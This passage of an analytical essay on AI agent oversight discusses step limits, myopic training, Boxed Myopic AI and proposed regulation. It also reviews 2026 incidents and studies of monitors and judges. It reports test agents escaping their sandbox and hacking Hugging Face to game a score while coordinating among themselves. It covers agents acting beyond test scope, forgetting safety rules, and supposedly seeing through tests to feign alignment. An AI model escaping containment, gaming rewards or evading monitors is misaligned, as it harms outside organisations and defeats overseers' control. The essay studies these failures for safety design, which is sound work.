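Christiano doesn't expect the condition to hold in practice. He introduced it to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of sudden, irreversible failures. He also points out that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong. If safeguards force every big change to happen in thousands of small pieces, but people don't understand any of them, the situation could deteriorate without any one decision doing much harm.

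A search for the fastest route to harm would miss this kind, because it happens slowly. A 50-minute limit would only divide the harm among many steps. The short reward horizon helps more, since the agent gets no extra reward for making the steps fit together. But an overseer who finds each step attractive could still reward the whole sequence by accident.

### What should the limit count?

Clock time is easy to enforce, and it matches the time people need to respond. But faster models and extra copies can do more work in 50 minutes, so the designers have to keep revising the limit. An agent might also spend most of those minutes waiting for a program to finish, and then the limit would interrupt it for no good reason.

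Counting actions removes the dependence on speed. Farquhar and colleagues note that most environments have a natural step, such as a turn of conversation or a single request to a web server. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to other software or interactions with people, not the words an agent generates while it reasons. If several agents work together, he would count their actions jointly.

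Counting actions is a problem because some do far more than others. A single command can run a script that issues ten thousand more, and deleting a draft counts the same as deleting an archive. A limit on the number of actions therefore needs a rule against bundling many of them into one.

Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need to do the same work. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it in a measure of capability that is also called a time horizon. The paper also cites OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. That figure is the same however long an agent takes.

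This unit is useful for threat modelling because security experts can often estimate how long an attack would take them. The designers then have to convert that estimate into the agent's time. An agent that works ten times as fast as a skilled person does more than eight hours of human work in 50 minutes. Such conversions are rough, since an agent may be very fast at one part of an attack and unable to do another.

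The 50% success rate used in such measures of capability is also too high a threshold for judging catastrophic risk. An agent with a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. A designer who looked only at the tasks the agent completes half the time would therefore set the limit too high.

The fourth option is to limit effects directly, for example by capping how much money the agent can spend, how many records it can change or how many people it can contact. These caps hold however fast the agent works, and they work for groups of copies if all the copies share one allowance. Farquhar and colleagues describe this sort of precaution for an agent that manages a data centre's workload. The agent could act freely within safe limits but not go beyond them. Similarly, an agent that uses a computer might be unable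 to delete files permanently.

But designers can only cap effects they have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues say this approach is limited to relatively well-understood environments, where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any given outcome. Osogami similarly objects that general measures of an agent's impact require somebody to observe the state of the world, which is possible in a grid puzzle but not in an open-ended environment where nobody knows what might trigger a catastrophe. He prefers to count actions partly because the agent can observe them directly.

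A designer could use several limits and stop the work at whichever comes first. The hospital's agent might pause after 50 minutes, after 200 outside actions or before any change to the backups. The time limit would give people time to respond, the action limit would restrict how much the agent could do if it became faster, and the rule about backups would protect what the designers most fear losing.

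### Boxed Myopic AI

The strictest limit on effects is to allow none until the episode ends. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a theoretical agent on this principle, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. To leave the room, the operator has to press a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. Any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. A time limit ensures that the episode eventually ends. BoMAI's rewards for the episode are therefore final before anything it did can affect the outside world.

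BoMAI maximises reward over the whole episode, so despite its name it isn't myopic in the one-step sense. It can ask a question early on because the answer will help it an hour later, but it can't gain from money, influence or computing power outside the room. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, call an agent unambitious when changing the outside world wouldn't help it to get reward. They contrast this with the usual expectation that an agent with almost any goal will seek power.

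However, BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it acts on what it believes. It might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that eventually tampers with the computer's memory. This wouldn't raise BoMAI's reward for the current episode, but BoMAI might try it anyway if it had the wrong model of the world. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a safe-looking causal diagram doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave well.

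BoMAI's method of forming beliefs is designed to address this. It considers a vast number of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as it learns, and plans with the most probable one. A model starts with a lower probability if it needs more memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies its starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra units reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

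The idea is that a model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, so it should need more memory than a model in which only the room matters, which can treat the rest of the world as frozen until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes, and that it relies on the mentor less and less.

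The proofs need strong assumptions. The true description of the world must be among the models that BoMAI considers, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no real computer could do. The safety proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that sufficiently accurate but harmful models need more memory than the true one.

Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the assumption about memory. They found that agents scoring above the median on a public leaderboard for RL tasks used more memory in larger environments. This fits the assumption, but it doesn't show that a model of a sealed room would need less memory than a model that includes the outside world. The safety result also holds only in the limit, so we can't use it to predict how long BoMAI might hold dangerous beliefs first.

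Even if the room is perfectly sealed, the agent can still affect the outside world, but only through the answers the operator takes out. BoMAI has an incentive to make its answers convincing, but to make them correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since people can find the mistakes and adjust. For example, the operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the previous proposal. This seems reasonable for research ideas that people can test, but less so for advice whose effects they can't undo.

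The box also rules out a lot of useful work. Cohen told Kraus that such an agent couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency, which would be inconvenient for some applications. The hospital's agent couldn't do its job, which is to change computers outside the room. In a talk abstract, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) lists myopia among several solutions that appear to unavoidably reduce a system's capability, and concludes that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

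### Two proposals for regulation

Competition discourages developers from adopting strict limits, so some researchers want the law to set them. One proposal would limit the goals developers design agents to pursue, and another would limit how long agents may act without supervision.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a ban on building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strict controls on the resources needed to build them. The paper's definition, which Kraus read out in his interview with Cohen, is an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better "over a long time horizon". Cohen gave RL agents with long horizons as the central example in current research.

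They argue that if people might withhold an agent's reward, an agent that maximises its long-run reward has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop, given the chance. They also think tests are unlikely to reveal this incentive in a very capable agent. Cohen explained to Kraus that developers could try to trick an agent into believing that a simulated chance to escape was real. This might work for years, until an agent saw through the trick and pretended to be aligned. The earlier successes would then be weak evidence about the agents that matter most.

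The definition Kraus read out gives no figure for a "long time horizon", so the proposal depends heavily on deciding which agents are "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggested estimating the resources and the kind of training needed to produce dangerous capabilities. The computation used in training could be one indicator, though he called it crude. Systems trained with too little computation to be dangerous would be exempt, as would systems that purely imitate people. Cohen accepted that the ban would also cover some harmless agents, and hoped that better research would reduce their number.

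Osogami thinks training computation is a poor guide to agents that get much of their ability from reasoning while they work. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human intervenes, regardless of how its developers trained it. Designers can exclude actions that are dangerous on their own, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and he expects short combinations of the remaining actions to carry little risk. Nobody can be confident that the same holds for thousands or millions of optimised actions.

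In its simplest form, Osogami's rule extends the limit by one action at a time. An agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low existential risk. Developers would submit the limit to a regulator, with an explanation of how they measure it and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent could count its own actions and, at the limit, either shut down or consult a human and continue under careful supervision.

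Following this rule could be extremely slow. If each one-action extension took a month, raising the limit from 100 actions to 200 would take more than eight years. Osogami intends to slow the growth of autonomy, but he presents the rule as a baseline for further research and mentions other ways to compare a new sequence of actions with those already known to be safe.

A more serious weakness is that a single extra action can complete a plan. The hospital's records would survive every action before the overwriting, so the safety of shorter sequences might be no evidence that the next one is safe. Osogami acknowledges that longer sequences aren't always more dangerous, and argues only that the number of dangerous sequences available grows with length. A threat model could help by identifying which actions would complete a known route to catastrophe.

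The two proposals would treat some agents very differently. If a developer trained an agent with a one-hour time horizon and users left it running for a month, it would probably exceed Osogami's limit but might not count as a long-term planning agent under Cohen and colleagues' proposal. An agent designed to pursue a ten-year goal could satisfy Osogami's limit by stopping for a human after every ten actions, but Cohen and colleagues would still ban it if it were capable enough.

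Limits on autonomous action are also harder to apply to groups of agents. Osogami would represent their combined behaviour as a graph and limit the total number of actions in it. A central controller could keep count, and agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. But agents might collaborate by chance, without knowing they are part of a group, and Osogami says he has no solution for that.

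## How quickly can today's AI agents do serious harm?

To set a safe step length, a designer needs to know how long an agent would take to do serious harm, and how long people would take to notice and stop it. We have figures for both from several incidents in 2026. The best documented happened in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data.

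### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the public internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

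The table gives the main events in UTC. The lockout date comes from METR and the rest from OpenAI's technical report.

| Time in July | Event | Hours since agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 8th, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | 0 |
| 8th, 16:01 | Agents start leaving each other messages | 16 |
| 10th, 09:41 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 58 |
| 11th, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives up internal data | 77 |
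| 11th, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own command on a Hugging Face server | 88 |
| 12th, by about 05:00 | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers | 101 |
| 13th | Hugging Face locks the agents out | 121 to 144 |
| 19th, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 276 |
| 19th, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the test runs | 282 |

The agents took 88 hours to run their first command, but most of them spent the first three days on other schemes. The break-in itself took about a day. They ran that command about eleven and a half hours after a server first leaked internal data, and got administrator-level access less than 13 hours later.

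The number of agents also grew quickly. Three hours after the first message on what became their main message board, 53 agents had posted there, and by 13 July about 1,200 had. Agents joined the move to Hugging Face even faster. METR estimates that about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when they got the first server's data, and that over 90% were by that afternoon, roughly 700 agents in all. A threat model that assumes one agent working alone could therefore be wrong within hours if the agents can find a way to communicate.

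OpenAI's list of key events doesn't include when Hugging Face first noticed the intruders. Between 33 and 56 hours passed from the first command to the lockout, but we can't tell how much of that time was detection and how much was response. METR had start and end times for each run but had to estimate when most actions in between happened. OpenAI also redacted some figures on the size of the experiments, so we know only that it launched tens of thousands of agents with varying budgets and that many ran for days.

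At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, though it suspects that some outside process killed them. The attack was already winding down when Hugging Face locked out the rest, so we can learn little from the lockout about how long defenders would need to stop a group still working at full strength.

### Noticing and stopping

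OpenAI's alert on 19 July came nearly eight days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers, and it concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems rather than the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

Responders began to stop the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the agents kept working in the meantime. At 2 hours and 40 minutes, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, and a little over an hour later they took control of an underlying machine. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

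The invented hospital in the previous section allowed 30 minutes for review and response, and its agent needed at least 133 minutes to cause a disaster. If the hospital's staff took as long as OpenAI did, no step would be short enough for them to stop the agent in time.

There had also been earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the same kind of test but advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents knocked an internal service offline. It repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. The shutdown came on 19 July, about 54 days after the first sighting. Much of the delay came from people not realising what they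 had seen, which faster alerts alone wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

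In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public website. The site's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, far faster than any of the human responses above, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

The search also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it happened in January and that the company found it only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Any average of these delays would probably be too low, because it could include only the incidents that somebody eventually found.

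A harmful action can also be very short. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including some where Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this happened on 18 July, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic reportedly took more than two months to discover it.

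Neither account gives the time Claude took to fill in the form. If it took a minute, the delay was more than 100,000 times as long. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator, but cutting the agent's step from an hour to ten minutes wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending it. To prevent harms that take a single action, somebody has to check the action before it happens, or the agent has to lack permission to take it.

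### Clock hours, agent-hours and human hours

The figure of "under 13 hours" is clock time, during which hundreds of agents were working. It isn't the length of task that the agents could handle, which METR measures in human-equivalent time (see the previous section).

If 500 agents worked through the first nine hours after that first command, they put in 4,500 agent-hours, more than two working years for one person, but not all of that work was useful. Hugging Face's figures, reported by Fortune (2026), show that the agents took 17,600 actions over the whole attack, most of which failed. The agents also duplicated each other's work and sometimes got in each other's way. The 4,500-hour total therefore doesn't tell us how long one agent would have taken alone. METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones by itself.

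Hugging Face says the attack ran from 9 to 13 July, which works out to an average of one action every 20 to 25 seconds. At that pace, a shared allowance of 200 outside actions would last little more than an hour.

Extra copies also slow the defenders down by leaving them more to read. Hugging Face said that AI attackers in general can replace failed attempts faster and leave more evidence for defenders to interpret. In METR's investigation, for example, three people spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying a single week of activity. They had AI agents read about 1,300 records of runs, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing, and still thought they had probably missed some errors in the analysis.

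People who deliberately misuse AI get the same advantage. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that an outsider who takes over the agent would be slower than the agent.

### Small risks that add up

An agent can also do harm by running long enough to make a mistake. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies at first, but dozens of messages later, after much unrelated work, the user asks it to continue tidying and it starts deleting emails without approval.

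Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (GHOST stands for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns"). They wrote 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance and similar work, with no attacker and no malicious instructions. Each scenario had four versions, which varied whether the history between the original rule and the resumed task was short or long, and whether the user repeated the rule at the end.

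GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. With a short history or a repeated rule, the figure was 1.0%. The long history was only about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,500 words, far less than an agent processes in a day.

The study's headline figure of 11.5% is a slightly different measure. Shen and colleagues ran every scenario five times, giving 515 pairs of long-history runs that differed only in whether the user repeated the rule. The figure is the share of pairs in which GPT-5.5 completed the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. This is better evidence that the missing reminder was responsible, because it excludes scenarios the model got wrong either way. The other models' figures ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

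If a user resumed ten such tasks, each with an independent 12.4% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be about 73%. Repeating the rule each time would cut that chance to about 10%.

Shen and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens if the work never ends. Consider each occasion on which the agent could break the rule, such as each email it might delete. Let εₖ be a minimum for the risk on the k-th occasion, given that the agent has behaved safely until then. The chance that it gets through n occasions without a violation is then

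$$\Pr(\text{no violation})\leq\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-\epsilon_k)\leq\exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\epsilon_k\right)$$

If the minimum risks add up to infinity, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the agent is certain to break the rule eventually. This holds even if the occasions aren't independent, because each minimum applies whatever happened earlier.

Whether the risks add up to infinity depends on how quickly they fall. The table shows the chance of at least one violation under three made-up patterns.

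| Risk on successive occasions | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Certain |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the occasion) | 26% | 41% | 53% | Certain |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

In the second row, failure is certain eventually but extremely slow to happen. The agent would still have about a 24% chance of no failures after a million occasions. An estimate of the actual risk is therefore much more useful to a designer than knowing that failure is certain eventually.

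The theorem also counts chances to break the rule, not messages or hours, so a week in which an agent reads emails and deletes nothing doesn't add to its cumulative risk. Each run in the experiments covered only one resumed task, so they don't show that a real agent's risk stays above some minimum over time.

But the risk can be much higher than 1%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, five independent runs would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one such case.

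Shen and colleagues reduced the forgetting with a program that picks out the old rules relevant to a new task, repeats them to the agent, and checks each action before it takes effect. With this program, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs. The true rate of rule-breaking could still be around half a percent, or somewhat higher because the runs repeat the same 103 scenarios.

These results are a reason not to rely on the agent to remember its own step limit. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its actions and stop when it reaches the limit. If the limit is just an instruction from the start of the conversation, the agent could forget it, as it does the rule about deleting emails. A timer or counter outside the agent would end the step even if the agent forgot the limit.

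### Why none of this was a catastrophe

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had enough access to do far more damage than they did. They took private data and source code and altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a live system. They were looking for clues about a test score, and destroying the company's data wouldn't have helped. In Anthropic's cases, the models were mostly trying to finish an exercise or a practice task.

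People could also undo most of what happened. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt the systems its agents had taken over. The July incident was therefore not a catastrophe by the recovery test in Lindner's rule, though the recovery took a while. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version still running. An agent trying to stay hidden might have lasted longer. One of METR's investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

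The July agents got from a first leak to administrator-level access in about a day. For a threat model, that is at best an upper limit on the fastest time, because a group that had this goal from the start, or a group of stronger models, might well have been quicker. But a day could be too pessimistic for a single agent in an ordinary product. The July agents had each other's help and none of the usual safeguards, and METR thinks OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks would likely have blocked many of their actions.

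Access is also only one stage of most disasters, and the later stages take very different amounts of time. An intruder with administrator-level access might erase a company's records in minutes. Making a biological weapon would involve waiting for deliveries and laboratory work, however fast the agent was, so a designer worried about both needs a separate time estimate for each.

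## How long a stretch of work can an overseer judge reliably?

Even if the designers of the iron-supplement agent are confident that it couldn't cause a catastrophe in a full day's work, a day might still be too long a step. Training reinforces whatever the overseer rates highly, so an overseer who can't tell a good day's work from a bad one will reinforce both. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. Designers therefore have to keep the step within both this limit and the time an agent would need to do serious harm.

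The overseer still has to catch single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be easier than judging a chain of steps of the same total length, because the agent can choose each step in a chain based on earlier results. An overseer can judge a plan for an hour of searching as it stands, but if the agent picks each search after reading the last results, the overseer has to judge whether each choice made sense given the results so far.

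Designers can also use AI systems to help people judge work that they couldn't judge well alone, an approach called amplified or scalable oversight. One system might check the agent's sources while another looks for flaws in its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts understand to the area under a spotlight. Amplified oversight widens the spotlight, and MONA keeps the agent inside it. Lindner expects designers to combine the two, and told Filan that they should measure how well a given scheme evaluates work on different timescales.

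### People checking AI work

Even very short work can be hard to judge. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman (2026) asked programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident, which suggests a risk for overseers who let an agent explain a step before they score it.

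People are much better at spotting an agent's mistakes when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that failed the automatic checks, or defective code that passed them. Participants readily noticed the failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

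In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a web-browsing agent. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at listing a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 at comparing the costs of aquarium tickets. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log showed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two. The researchers then redesigned the display, which helped 12 new participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When these participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

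None of these studies compared the same kind of work at different lengths, so the ticket comparison may simply have been easier to get subtly wrong than the pizza order.

### AI judges and longer runs

Several experiments with AI judges break down the results by length. *StepShield* (2026) tests whether a judge catches a rogue agent in time, and *DeFA* (2026) tests whether it can name the exact step where a run went wrong. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks judges to pick the better of two runs, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

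| Experiment | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| *StepShield*, score for timely detection | 0.71 (3–8 steps) | 0.47 (15–20 steps) |
| *DeFA*, exact step found | 45.8% (11–32 steps) | 17.2% (33–130 steps) |
| Wang and colleagues, better run chosen | 60.2% (1–5 turns) | 65.8% (over 30 turns) |

The first two rows suggest that longer work is harder to judge, but the drop in the second is partly because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A random guess would find the right step about once in 20 tries in a 20-step run and once in 80 in an 80-step run. An overseer who only has to decide whether the work is acceptable doesn't face this problem.

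In the third row, the AI judges were slightly more accurate on the longest runs than on the shortest, and most accurate (71.8%) on runs of 16 to 20 turns. But Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped sharply when the text exceeded 32,000 tokens, with several judges doing worse than chance. That result probably rests on few comparisons, since even the category with the longest runs averaged only about 6,500 tokens. GPT-5 got 84% right on easy tasks with a single request and 46% on hard tasks with several. But the researchers defined "hard" by both the number of turns and the complexity of the constraints, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from length.

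Failures also make runs longer, which makes it easy to confuse length with difficulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Its main example is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes that made only two changes to the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. An overseer who checked just those two changes would have seen what mattered.

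*The Oversight Gap* (2026) separates the two better. It varies the length of a run from 2 to 64 turns by adding turns irrelevant to the monitor's decision. When the transcript contained no evidence that could settle the question, monitors scored about 50% at every length. Once this was remedied, length affected some monitors much more than others. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short runs but barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short runs did not predict this drop. A designer therefore can't assume that a judge that is reliable on ten-minute steps will be reliable on a day of work.

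Showing a judge more of the run doesn't always help either. In *StepShield*, the judge scored 0.59 when given the previous five steps and 0.55 when given all the previous steps. But a judge given only five steps can't connect a lax checklist with a careless review several hours later.

### Does debate extend the range?

In debate, AI systems argue for opposing conclusions and a judge decides between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker judge produces better reward labels with debate than when it sees only the answer. The paper also describes 2025 research in which debate did best of several oversight methods across four games, though every method succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

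*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate can correct a mistaken human judge but not necessarily a mistaken AI judge. Its questions were hard because they required specialist knowledge rather than many steps, so the results may not apply to a day of agent work.

Another approach is to split the work into parts and judge each one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and leaves open how often that is true of difficult safety research. In the iron-supplement review, checking whether one trial was randomised is easier than judging the whole review. But somebody still has to decide whether the trials, taken together, answer this person's question, and splitting the work doesn't make that decision easier.

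### Forecasting harm from part of a run

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained an AI monitor to predict delayed harm. In one example, an agent sets up graphics software and later, while preparing a different job, plans to update a driver. The update looks routine but would break the graphics software. A monitor that checked only the latest action would probably allow it.

Their monitor, VANGUARD, reads the run so far and writes a forecast of what is likely to happen next. It then uses the run and the forecast to decide whether to stop the agent. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 75,180 partial runs in which AI systems played both the agent and its tools. GPT-5.5 labelled each partial run as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what followed. During training, a forecast earned more reward if it matched what followed and if it led to correct decisions.

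On four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 39.7% of runs without a monitor, 23.0% with other defences and 7.1% with VANGUARD. One benchmark also included ordinary tasks, and the agent completed 68% of them with VANGUARD, the same as without a monitor. A more cautious version of VANGUARD let through about half as much harm, but the agent completed only 46% of the ordinary tasks.

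Much of the improvement seems to have come from the forecasts. On the three benchmarks where the researchers tested this, the average rate of harm was 7.2% with VANGUARD and 14.9% with a version that never learned to forecast. Replacing the forecast with a summary of what actually happened next lowered the rate to 5.2%.

They also limited how much of each run the monitor could see. The rate was about 43% without a monitor, 28.0% when the monitor saw only the first quarter of the run, 17.5% with half, 12.1% with three quarters and 7.2% with all of it. Seeing the first quarter was therefore enough to prevent roughly a third of the harm.

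This shows how much harder it is to judge work early, as MONA's overseer must when scoring the first hour of a day without seeing the rest. It doesn't show whether long runs are harder to judge than short ones, because the runs stayed the same. Xiong and colleagues used VANGUARD to block actions, not to reward them, so an agent trained to earn its approval might find weaknesses that these benchmarks didn't reveal.

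### Foreseeing the score but not the means

Better forecasts can make an overseer less safe. Consider three overseers who see the iron-supplement agent draft its lax checklist:

- **A novice** doesn't realise that the checklist will lead to a high mark. It just looks thin, so the novice prefers a stricter one.
- **An expert** foresees the high mark and sees that the agent will get it with a careless review, so the expert rejects the checklist.
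- **A forecaster** foresees the high mark but not the reason for it, and approves.

Filan raised this problem with Lindner and called the forecaster's position a "middle zone of knowledge". When the forecaster is in that zone, the agent gets credit for setting up the hack, much as it would under ordinary RL.

Lindner agreed that such an overseer would do badly but thought the novice's and expert's positions were more likely. An overseer in the middle would have to predict the future very well without realising that the path to it was bad. Someone who imagines how a plan will unfold usually imagines it working by means they understand, so if they don't think of the hack, they don't foresee its reward either.

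Filan had started from researcher Richard Ngo's argument about an AI system that writes a book. In it, an overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and likes it, without noticing that the book will be propaganda. Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could earn the highest approval even under myopic training. But he thought training was unlikely to find one, because it makes small improvements and the first steps toward a hack would usually earn no extra reward.

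Filan then described a hypothetical case in which they would. An AI system that designs chemicals happens to find one that makes people slightly woozy and more willing to approve of things. The overseer foresees approving of it later, takes this as a good sign, and approves now. Each slightly stronger version earns more approval. Lindner offered no reason why this wouldn't happen in the hypothetical, and said the question was how often real tasks are like that. He also thought people who watched a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more suspicious than people who had already taken it.

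He conceded that prediction markets could put an overseer in the middle zone, as in the earlier example of traders who bet on the lax checklist. But the market may be safe if none of the traders think of the hack.

Filan gave the example of an agent that hands its goal to another optimiser. Lindner saw the same problem there, because approving the goal in effect means approving whatever the optimiser later does to reach it. Lindner said he had no general way to design approval that avoids this.

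How often the middle zone occurs probably depends on the kind of help an overseer gets. A tool that predicts only the final mark could turn a novice into a forecaster, which would be worse than no tool. A tool that describes what the agent is likely to do, as VANGUARD's summaries are meant to, gives the overseer a chance to notice the careless review. Longer steps may also make the problem worse, because an overseer who can't follow a whole day's work has more reason to rely on a predicted score.

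### A test with planted faults

Designers could find out how long a step their judges can handle by planting faults in real work and counting how many the judges catch. They also need to test the judges on clean copies of the same work, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, and an AI judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults. It would have flagged the clean copies just as often, because their requests and replies were the same. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these kinds and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

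For the iron-supplement agent, a test could have four stages:

1. Collect ordinary runs of ten minutes, an hour and a day, and have experts confirm that they are sound.
2. Copy each run and plant one fault in the copy. Some faults should be obvious, such as a wrong dose. Others should be silent, such as leaving out a relevant trial, or should prepare a later hack, as the lax checklist does.
3. Insert some of the ten-minute faults, unchanged, into runs of an hour and a day. If the judges start to miss them, the cause is length and not a harder fault.
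4. Give the judges a mixture of clean and faulty runs, with the AI help and review time they would have in training. No judge should see both copies of a run.

The table gives invented results. The last column assumes an eight-hour day and independent false alarms.

| Step | Faulty steps flagged | Clean steps flagged | Clean days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 96% | 1% | 38% |
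| An hour | 90% | 6% | 39% |
| A day | 70% | 40% | 40% |

The judges wrongly flag about the same share of clean days at every length. False alarms rise from 1% to 40% because a day contains 48 ten-minute steps, each with its own chance of a false alarm. However, the judges catch a smaller share of faults as the stretches get longer. The 70% in the bottom row also overstates how well they can tell faulty days from clean ones, because they flag 40% of days with nothing wrong.

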